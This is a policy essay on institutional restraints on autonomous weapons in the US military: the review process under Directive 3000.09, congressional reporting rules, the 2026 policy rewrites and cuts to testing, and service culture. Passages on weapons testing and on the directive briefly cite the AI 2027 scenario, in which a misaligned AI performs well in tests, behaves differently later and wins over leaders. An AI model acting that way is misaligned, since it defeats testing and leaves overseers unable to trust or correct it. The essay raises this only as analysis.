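The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this wording in 2023. In an annotated copy of the directive, CNAS (2023) explained that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it had been a key part of the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons.

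A 2018 US government white paper described "appropriate" as "a flexible term" and said that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service interprets the term to mean that people must be broadly involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

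Official accounts disagree about whether the directive keeps a human in the loop. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concludes that someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but that the weapon can then operate alone. The directive's text supports the second account, since it provides for weapons that pick targets with no further human input. The official's statement can be correct only if being "in the loop" includes activating the weapon.

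Other requirements are firmer. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will break off or request instructions if it can't. For example, if the captain at the port authorizes thirty minutes of automatic fire, the system must not fire for longer. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off.

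But the directive, like the treaties, sets no maximum period or area for a single order, so a general who wanted a machine to defend the coast for six months could say that six months was the intended period.

### The senior review

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from top officials twice, before formal development and again before the military puts them into operational use. Both times, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must agree. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before operational use. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and Joint Staff officers advises the officials.

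At the development stage, the reviewers must verify that the weapon will allow appropriate human judgment, stay within limits of time and place, and account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a finished legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in service. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

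A weapon needs no senior review if it can operate only semi-autonomously, or if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Two more exemptions cover defensive autonomous systems that an operator supervises and that select only equipment as targets. The first is for protecting staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles from attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. The second is for protecting deployed drones.

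The captain's response to sixty incoming drones fits this exemption well because the port has people in it, the targets are machines and an operator can intervene. No under secretary would have to review the system. The drones over the valley are hunting crewed vehicles on the enemy's side of the front, so they would need both approvals. The captain's superiors would need specific approval before using the port's system for an attack.

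Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary testing and procurement. The services submit the weapons that need senior review, so the organisation that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about which procedure applies. A service can ask the working group whether a particular weapon needs that review. Pentagon rules call for a written record when officials decide that a weapon is exempt.

After a weapon's initial operational tests, engineers must test any further changes to make sure that safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those originally approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, changes that come from machine learning also require renewed testing. These rules would be very hard to follow with an AI system that learned continuously while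 defending a coast.

Any of the four officials who take part in the review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers the senior approvals and the checklist that goes with them, but not the directive's separate rules on human judgment, testing and legal review.

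No weapon is publicly known to have passed the review. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States has developed, or is developing, lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the reviewers are, since they may have approved every request, turned down several or received hardly any.

### What Congress has added

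Congress added a reporting requirement in each of three successive annual defence laws. The fiscal 2024 law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within thirty days and explain the reasons. The fiscal 2025 law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 law requires notice of any waiver.

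These duties make it harder to loosen the rules without Congress knowing, but they don't let Congress block a change in advance. The committees can hold hearings after a change or cut off money in a later bill, but in a short war both might come too late.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could extend the rules to some of the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a measure that would require the Pentagon to issue guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force.

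The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that version would write the directive's review process into law and spell out more of what human judgment requires. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut them down, and record how they chose targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. A separate clause would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

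Most of this comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. Neither party on the committee was trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces, since the same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Congress had not completed the bill by early December, so it could still change or drop these provisions. If the Senate's text became law, a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new directive. Another Senate bill, S. 4697, defines the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy as the June 2022 document "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later rewrite of the strategy would not alter the bill's meaning.

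### The changes of 2026

While Congress debated making the rules permanent, the administration was loosening some and preparing to rewrite others. In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, which called for an "AI-first" military, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The memorandum also provided for a body that could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, though there is no public sign that anyone has used this power to waive its requirements.

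In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides staffs across the services in choosing and striking targets. The revision reportedly envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor it. Bloomberg examined the internal document in June. A Russian-language summary of its report, Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), describes a more important future role for AI in target selection. This evidence is thin and second-hand, and the Russian headline, that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, makes a stronger claim than the summary itself.

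Still, moving from approval to monitoring would be a real change, because a strike that would have waited while a person hesitated or was busy would go ahead instead. But doctrine doesn't override the directive, so a weapon that a person only monitored would need senior review unless it was exempt.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a weapon could meet the definition without anyone approving its targets.

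Another definition leaves less room for AI. The memorandum describes the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which authority passes, and it calls for the new directive to respect that chain. Read literally, this excludes an AI commander, but it would not stop a human commander from letting an AI system act on its own for months.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In the defence law for fiscal 2025, Congress had separately endorsed the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and that statement survives. A new president can discard a predecessor's memorandum much more easily than repeal a law.

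Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace of the rewrite, asking Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies while changing the policy on a "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Definitions may matter more than the approval procedure, because a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon would let more weapons avoid senior review even if the review itself stayed the same.

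The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one. If it has, the defence committees should have received notice. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new policy on military AI may never be published.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to begin operating by October 2027. A command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, but Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders expect the secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not arrive. They mean authority over people and budgets, not permission for machines to fire. Even so, the command will give autonomous weapons a four-star advocate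 inside the Pentagon while officials decide how tightly to regulate them.

### A restraint imposed by a supplier

Anthropic, which supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon, refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A district court sided with Anthropic in March, but an appeals court ruled against it in April, according to the Congressional Research Service.

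The Pentagon turned to other vendors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* interprets this clause to mean that a supplier could not withdraw a deployed model, even over safety concerns. A company can still refuse to sell, but this slows a military down only if no competitor will sell something similar without conditions.

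### British, NATO and Australian formulas

America's allies use similar language. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The British government has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. NATO's 2021 principles closely follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. They call for members to apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care" to AI and to keep clear human responsibility for it. Australia told a UN expert group in 2019 that it relied on a "system of control" that covers a weapon's whole life, from design and legal review to training and the orders for a mission.

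None of these formulas requires a person to approve each shot, and governments can revise them as the Pentagon can revise its directive. But Britain and Australia are also bound by a treaty, Additional Protocol I, and no minister can waive their duty under Article 36 to determine whether any new weapon would be unlawful. A state must give a year's notice to leave the Protocol, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The United States never joined, so it reviews new weapons under its own directives. Article 36 requires only that states check whether a weapon is lawful, and many autonomous weapons probably are.

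### How much a rule restrains the people who own it

The directive only weakly restrains the leaders who control it, because they can waive or rewrite it. A deputy secretary alone can waive the senior review. The defence secretary can replace the whole directive, and the president has told him to update it. The under secretaries who sit on the review are political appointees, and the president can dismiss them. The leaders whom the AI wins over in *AI 2027* could therefore change the rule instead of breaking it.

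Directive 3000.09 puts much tighter limits on everyone below the senior civilians who can sign a waiver. Neither a colonel nor a four-star commander in the field can sign one to send out a weapon that picks its own targets. Most wartime pressure to relax human control would probably start with officers like these, who would have to persuade a senior civilian to take responsibility by name, knowing that Congress would hear about it.

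Defenders of such rules can also point out that the rules affect weapons years before anyone considers waiving them. Engineers add shut-off procedures, status displays and limits on time and area because the directive requires them. A programme manager who wants to avoid two rounds of senior approval can keep a human choosing the targets. If many managers do this, the review process makes American weapons less autonomous even if reviewers never reject one. This is plausible, but nobody outside the Pentagon can measure the effect because there is no public record of the reviews.

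In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 relies on some of those guidelines because it requires AI in weapons to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles.

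The safeguards in a weapon's design can also be changed easily. The directive requires engineers to be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly so that they can fix dangerous behaviour, but this also makes it easy to relax a limit. The six-hour limit on the drones over the valley may be a single setting, which a technician could take minutes to change to six days. Testing how the drones behave on the fifth day would take much longer, and the waiver for urgent military need does not remove the duty to test them.

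## Why buying and testing weapons slows autonomy

Before anyone can decide how long a drone may search for and attack targets without human control, the Army has to buy and test it. Sceptics count that process among the restraints on autonomy because it takes years, and because the officials who run it usually have more to lose from a bad weapon than from a late one.

### From requirement to fielding

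Buying a weapon starts with a requirement, a document that describes what the force needs, such as a drone that can find armoured vehicles while the enemy jams its radio link. A staff officer writes it and other offices comment. If the finished drone can't tell a bus from a troop carrier, people will ask why the officer left that out, but if the document takes two years to agree, every office that commented shares the blame. It is therefore safer for the officer to ask for too much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) names overly prescriptive requirements as a persistent cause of delay.

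Next the service must ask Congress for money, long before it can spend any, and lawmakers approve most funds for a stated purpose. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Steckler that the new centre needed room to experiment when he sought funds for it, but appropriators wanted a line-by-line account. He left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes". An official whose experiment fails has to defend that budget line the following year, but no Pentagon official takes the blame when money arrives late, often because Congress couldn't agree on a full budget and passed a stopgap.

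A contracting officer then signs a deal with a manufacturer. A flexible agreement with a small firm might save a year, but auditors will examine it closely if the firm fails, and nobody gets in trouble for choosing the standard contract. A programme manager supervises the work against cost, schedule and performance targets that officials set before design began. The manager does answer for delays, but often moves to another post before the weapon arrives.

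Testers who don't work for the programme manager have ordinary soldiers use the drones in conditions as close to combat as can be arranged. If the testers clear a drone that later destroys a bus, investigators will read their report, whereas asking for another month of trials makes them look careful, even if the programme manager complains.

Finally, a commander receives the drones and is responsible for how the unit uses them. If the drones arrive three years late, soldiers may have died because they didn't have them, but it would be hard to trace those deaths to a staff officer who asked for another round of comments.

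People who call the Pentagon risk-averse are mostly describing a difference in how visible failures and delays are. A failed weapon can be traced to a date, a place and a responsible official, while the people harmed by a late one may never learn what they went without. Delays do sometimes cause scandals, as when American troops in Iraq lacked vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but failures have shaped the rules more. Steckler describes how each cost overrun or failed programme encouraged new rules, until the system rewarded compliance above everything else. Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

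### Twelve years, and what the figure measures

In July 2026 GAO reported that major programmes take an average of just over twelve years from their start to their first usable capability. The 43 programmes that had delivered took an average of 132 months, and 17 that had not expected to need 149. GAO expects the average to rise because several programmes have no new delivery date and others have kept their dates but postponed the tests that must come first.

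The figure covers submarines, satellites, missiles and other programmes that cost billions of dollars. It is a poor guide to cheap drones and a worse one to software. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. Procurement delays weapons much more than it delays software that advises people, so it is a weak barrier to delegation in practice.

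Much of the delay in buying weapons comes from engineering. Crewed frigates are late too, so the twelve-year average doesn't show that anyone was reluctant to trust a machine. The Pentagon's faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to deliver within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 costly programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with technology that wasn't ready. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

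### Why learning software is hard to test

Testing could be a more lasting obstacle. Engineers who fire a shell on a hot day and a cold day can predict fairly well how it will fly on a mild one. Image-recognition software is harder to predict because it learns patterns nobody chose from its training pictures, and it may fail in conditions that fall between two it handled well. Testers therefore need many trials.

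Suppose the Army wants to show that the valley drones mistake fewer than one bus in a thousand for a troop carrier. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of flying *n* independent passes over a bus without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim 95 per cent confidence, testers need a flawless run so long that a drone with an error rate of one in a thousand would achieve it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

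0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone makes fewer than one error per 1,000 passes, testers need about 3,000 passes without an error. If the drone makes one mistake, the total rises to about 4,740. Twenty flawless passes would show only that the error rate is probably below 14 per cent.

Three thousand passes are feasible because the drone needs only its camera, not its warhead. At thirty a day, they take a hundred days. But the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the Army wants the same assurance by day and by night, in four kinds of weather, over four kinds of terrain, and with and without jamming, it must test 64 combinations, which takes 192,000 passes.

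An enemy will look for conditions the tests didn't cover. Steckler recalls a test in which US Marines got past a camera that used AI to spot people, some under cardboard boxes and others disguised as trees, and reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. Random sampling can't estimate how often a drone will fail when an enemy chooses the conditions to make it fail.

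Updates can also make software worse at tasks it used to handle well. If engineers retrain it on day sixty because it confuses dust with smoke, the new version may do better in dust and worse at night. When researchers trained self-driving vehicles on data from crashes, for example, the vehicles swerved so violently that they caused more crashes. Even software that doesn't learn can regress. According to Steckler, THAAD, an American missile-defence system first fielded in 2008, was still failing tests after software upgrades in 2020. Strictly, each new version needs its own 3,000 passes. Testers can instead rerun a sample of the old cases and judge that the rest still hold, which is often sensible, but they can then no longer quote the 95 per cent figure.

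Simulation could supply the missing trials if the military had realistic data to build it from. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. No similar dataset exists for a battlefield that no American drone has flown over. The manager of Project Linchpin, an Army effort to supply trustworthy AI, said in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The Navy was keeping only a tiny share of the data its warships' sensors produced.

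Armies have reason to test autonomous weapons more heavily than human gunners, because every drone that runs the same software has the same flaws. An error that testers missed could therefore affect drones across a whole front at once. Human gunners also make plenty of mistakes, and no army makes them identify thousands of vehicles before giving them a gun, but two gunners rarely make exactly the same mistake on the same night.

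The standard can also reasonably vary with the stakes. Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, recommends matching the test to the required level of safety, so that a new fuel-planning tool is first used somewhere less dangerous than a flight across an ocean. Units can similarly try cheap drones in the field and discard the ones that perform poorly, which is how Ukraine cut its approvals to as little as two weeks. Autonomy can spread this way through jobs where mistakes do little harm, long before anyone has shown that it is safe in more dangerous ones.

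Standing authority is at the other extreme. If one trial is an AI system defending a coast for six months, 3,000 trials would take 1,500 years to run one after another. Evidence that the system was safe would have to come from simulations or from smaller, shorter commands. The calculation also assumes that a system behaves in war as it did in the test, but Agent-5, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, would have a strong reason to do well in tests and act differently later. However, no law requires 95 per cent confidence, so a government could accept much weaker evidence.

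### Fire Scout and Replicator

The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that watches an area and helps other weapons find targets, shows how long testing can take even when commanders are impatient. Steckler's timeline begins with an urgent request in 2011. The Navy awarded Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft flew a year later. It then went through six more years of development and safety assessments before the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. A series of accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of the aircraft and stopped all testing.

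Eight years passed between the urgent request and the clearance, although nobody was proposing to let Fire Scout decide whom to attack. So the case is evidence that procurement is slow, but not that officers slow it down to keep authority for themselves. The accidents also show that long testing doesn't guarantee a reliable machine.

The Biden administration tried to bypass the usual acquisition process with the Replicator Initiative. In 2023 it promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the initiative had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small armed drones that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

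Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. Kathleen Hicks had used the services' existing money, hoping to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. Because the money came through the services, they insisted on using contracts they already had, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Such contracts favour products a service already knows, such as the Switchblade. Its operator picks the target from a video feed, so a programme meant to supply autonomous systems in large numbers mostly bought a weapon that keeps a person in charge of each attack. This happened without anyone having to object to autonomy. American industry's limited capacity to build drones also kept the numbers down.

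A purchase can go much faster when the design is simple and somebody has already proved it in war. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a small American company, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone it copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were flying LUCAS in combat less than a year later.

### What the Pentagon removed in 2025 and 2026

Hegseth has set out to reverse the incentives. In a November 2025 speech, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). He was willing to accept more failed purchases if troops got what they needed sooner.

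The Pentagon abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its notoriously slow process for approving requirements. Portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a whole category of weapons, also replaced the executives who had run groups of programmes. This makes it much clearer whom to blame if a category falls behind.

Reformers have promised faster procurement before. Steckler cites an official history of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009, subtitled *An Elusive Goal*, and notes that the F-35 fighter has had a single office with centralised authority since 2001 and still had more than a decade of delays. Abolishing the requirements process may also leave companies unsure what to build, because that process defined the minimum a weapon must do.

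The cuts to testing went deeper. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant and promised to save $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 45 posts in January 2026 and found that the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, but the office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight.

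Some of the losses bear directly on autonomy. The office closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and its staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, including jamming, the main reason militaries want drones that can act alone. The office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the faster purchasing route, which staff told GAO the services could use to avoid operational tests. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not identify any cases.

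The Pentagon could have tried to speed up testing instead of shrinking it. In December 2025 GAO made thirteen recommendations for this, including involving testers from the start and testing in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter published by Senator Warren's office. The lawmakers also complained that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

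On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary. His order, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), covers small drones, most unmanned boats and ground vehicles, and software for autonomy and swarming, but not existing major programmes. The manager can redirect the services' drone budgets, set safety standards, decide when a system is ready for mass production and oversee its operational tests. The order calls speed of execution "paramount". In August the Department of the Navy (2026) appointed its own similar manager, saying that past practices had "dispersed accountability" and slowed delivery.

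The manager must report progress to the deputy secretary every month, so one identifiable person is now accountable for delays. The manager can also stop a bad drone from being fielded, but would then have to explain the delay. Independent testers exist to spare buyers that conflict of interest, and there are now far fewer of them.

Deliveries have increased. The Pentagon said in November that the manager's office had supplied Central Command with more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems during 2026 for about $782 million, or roughly $31,000 each, Newsroom America reported. The total covers very different equipment and doesn't show how many systems, if any, choose their own targets. Still, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones in two years, so a determined secretary was able to loosen this restraint quickly.

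### Whether faster buying leads to more delegation

Buying a weapon and authorising it to act alone are separate decisions. Under Hegseth's order, the drone manager's power to direct other organisations "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces", and the senior review still applies. The manager could therefore buy drones in large numbers without giving any of them authority to act alone.

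But large numbers of drones create pressure to delegate. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, while the US Army's new course lasts three weeks. A battalion with four hundred drones and thirty competent pilots can leave most of the drones on the ground, or it can let each pilot supervise a dozen and leave more of the choices to software. Leaving drones on the ground does little harm in a quiet sector, but a commander who is losing ground will find it hard not to use them.

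Thin testing could also slow the adoption of autonomy, by making commanders distrust the systems they receive. Steckler thinks trust will ultimately determine how widely forces use AI. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler, who heard this from a defence official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. This is a single second-hand account, but it shows that an officer can delay using a system that the Pentagon has already approved and paid for. Two former heads of the testing office have warned that the cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most", and troops whose tools have failed them will be slower to rely on the next one.

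Commanders can distrust a weapon for its poor testing only if they know the testing was poor. When testers have no time to find a fault, or the Pentagon takes their reports off its website, an approved drone looks to the commander much like any other. The most likely early effect of less thorough testing is therefore misplaced trust, which lasts until something goes visibly wrong. In a long period of small operations, a few accidents might make officers cautious again before they had delegated much. A force that receives tens of thousands of drones shortly before a major war would discover their faults during the fighting, when it might have nothing else to use.

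## Service culture and officers' careers

Better testing would remove one reason for officers to distrust AI, but some officers also object to machines that work well. A fighter pilot may accept that a drone can do the job and still oppose giving it the job. Sceptics who expect military culture to keep machines out of command rely on this reluctance, which can come from culture itself or from career ambition.

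Service culture is the shared beliefs within a military service about what it is for and which of its members matter most. Many people in the US Air Force, for example, see controlling the sky as its main purpose and fighter pilots as its most important members. Officers' career interests depend on what gets them promoted. An officer who has spent fifteen years mastering one aircraft has a lot to lose if the service stops needing that aircraft.

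Culture and career interest usually lead officers to the same position on AI, since services tend to promote the people they admire, but the two motives lead to different predictions. Resistance that comes from culture should appear even where nobody loses a post, and it should outlast a change in the promotion rules. Resistance that comes from career interest should be strongest among people whose jobs AI would take, and it should end when a new career path opens. A defence secretary can order the services to create that path, but can't change whom they admire by order.

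### Resistance where nobody loses a post

The Army's Gray Eagle drone and the Air Force's Predator were almost the same aircraft, but the two services used them differently. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, Scharre (2014) described Air Force officers in flight suits flying Predators with a joystick from mock cockpits in the United States. Army Gray Eagles took off and landed automatically, and enlisted soldiers directed them from a console. The Army sent those soldiers to the war zone, even though an internal study in 2011 had found that soldiers at home could fly extra missions at very low cost.

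No soldier would have lost a post if the Army had acted on that study. Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, thinks the Army refused because soldiers believe that going to war is what soldiers do. He also mentions a more self-interested motive, Army leaders' fear that the Air Force would end up with their drones if they copied its methods.

The Air Force was willing to fly drones from another continent but resisted letting one person control several at once, which some officers regarded as leaving the aircraft "out of control". In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million towards better technology for multi-aircraft control, but four years later the Air Force still had not complied. The Army was about to introduce a control station from which one operator could fly two Gray Eagles. Controlling several aircraft at once requires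 handing more of the work to software, so the Army, where piloting has much less prestige, went further towards autonomy. A government that meets cultural resistance in one service may therefore be able to assign the technology to another.

Ground troops offer another test, because their jobs don't depend on whether the aircraft overhead has a pilot. The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald asked American troops about air support and found that they considered drones "riskier and less trustworthy than manned aircraft" (quoted in Anderson, Blair and colleagues, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, 2018). Schneider and Macdonald distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete the mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) accepted that the research had exposed limitations in the drones of the time,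 but predicted that troops would learn to trust them. If so, much of the reluctance was a practical judgment about equipment, and the finding is weaker evidence of cultural resistance than it first seems.

According to *Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022), a dissertation by Scott Cuomo, a Marine officer, found that senior Marine aviators had protected the Corps' plan for new crewed aircraft at the expense of the infantry's long-standing request for an armed drone. This is what we would expect if officers resist out of career interest, since the aviators' own aircraft were competing for the money.

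### Four theories of what ends resistance

Carl Builder, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the classic account of service identity in *The Masks of War* (1989). The Hamiltonian Journal quotes him as saying that the American services have "distinct and enduring personalities", and he argued that their own institutional interests shape them more than politicians or foreign threats do. In *The Icarus Syndrome* (1994), Builder applied this to the Air Force's early lack of enthusiasm for ballistic missiles, which threatened to replace bombers. In his account, the Air Force embraced missiles because it feared what would happen to its aircraft if another service controlled missiles and space. On this theory, a service accepts a technology it dislikes when a rival service looks likely to get it instead.

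In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen studied Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces rarely reform themselves. They change when a foreign threat alarms civilian leaders enough to intervene, often with the help of a few unconventional officers. British ministers, for example, pushed the Royal Air Force to invest in fighter defences when its leaders preferred bombers.

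Stephen Rosen disagreed, arguing in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that successful peacetime innovation begins with respected senior officers who see that the security environment has changed. In his account, they develop a new theory of how to win, translate it into new tasks and create promotion paths for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. The US Navy did this for carrier aviation between the wars, when Rear Admiral William Moffett and his allies made sure that aviators could rise to command. The method is slow because the young officers need time to reach senior rank.

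Schneider and Macdonald developed the newest of these theories in *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), a history of the American drone arsenal. They identify two influential beliefs: that technology advances in sudden revolutions that reward whoever moves first, and that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so the military should take its people out of danger. They argue that service identities then determine which machines survive, and they call these identities "far more powerful than any capacity-based reasoning". On their account, resistance would end when influential people believed in a machine and could fit it into their service's idea of itself.

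Robert Coventry, who reviewed the book for a CIA journal in 2026, objected that it almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. The CIA has no pilot culture, so it would have been a good test of whether service identity matters as much as the book argues. Coventry also complained that the book doesn't say who should change the arsenal or how.

The belief about casualties helps explain why the United States bought so many remotely controlled aircraft. But it gives the military no reason to let a machine choose targets, because a pilot flying one of those aircraft from Nevada is already safe. The belief in revolutions does give the military a reason, and a similar fear of coming second motivates the generals in *AI 2027*.

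None of the four theories treats resistance as permanent. Posen's is the most worrying for someone sceptical of ceding authority to AI, because under it a frightened president could overrule the services quickly, whereas under Rosen's a society would have decades of warning.

### Apaches and Shadows

The US Army spent about eleven years trying to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. The idea came from a success in Iraq, where in 2006 the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade combined a battalion of Apaches with the drones of Task Force ODIN, a unit that hunted roadside bombs and important enemy fighters. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, told Steckler that the aircraft killed the enemy without American casualties in 80 per cent of missions when they worked alone and in up to 95 per cent when they worked together. These are a commander's figures for his own unit, so they warrant some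 caution.

Steckler's *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026) attributes the result to flexibility. Ball's soldiers used armed and unarmed drones, modified them during the deployment and gave them jobs that no helicopter was doing, such as relaying radio messages beyond the range of ground towers.

The programme that began in 2014 had the narrower purpose of finding targets for the Apaches as the Army retired its Kiowa Warrior scout helicopters. The Army chose the Shadow drone, which was familiar and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle. Breaking Defense reported that an Army colonel called the pairing part of a "bridging strategy". An Apache crew could watch the Shadow's video in the cockpit or take control of the drone from the front seat.

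Early official accounts were favourable. The U.S. Army's *First unit fields Apache-Shadow combo* reported a successful operational test in May 2014, and Shephard's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* cited officials who said the pairing had made a "significant impact" during its first tour of Iraq.

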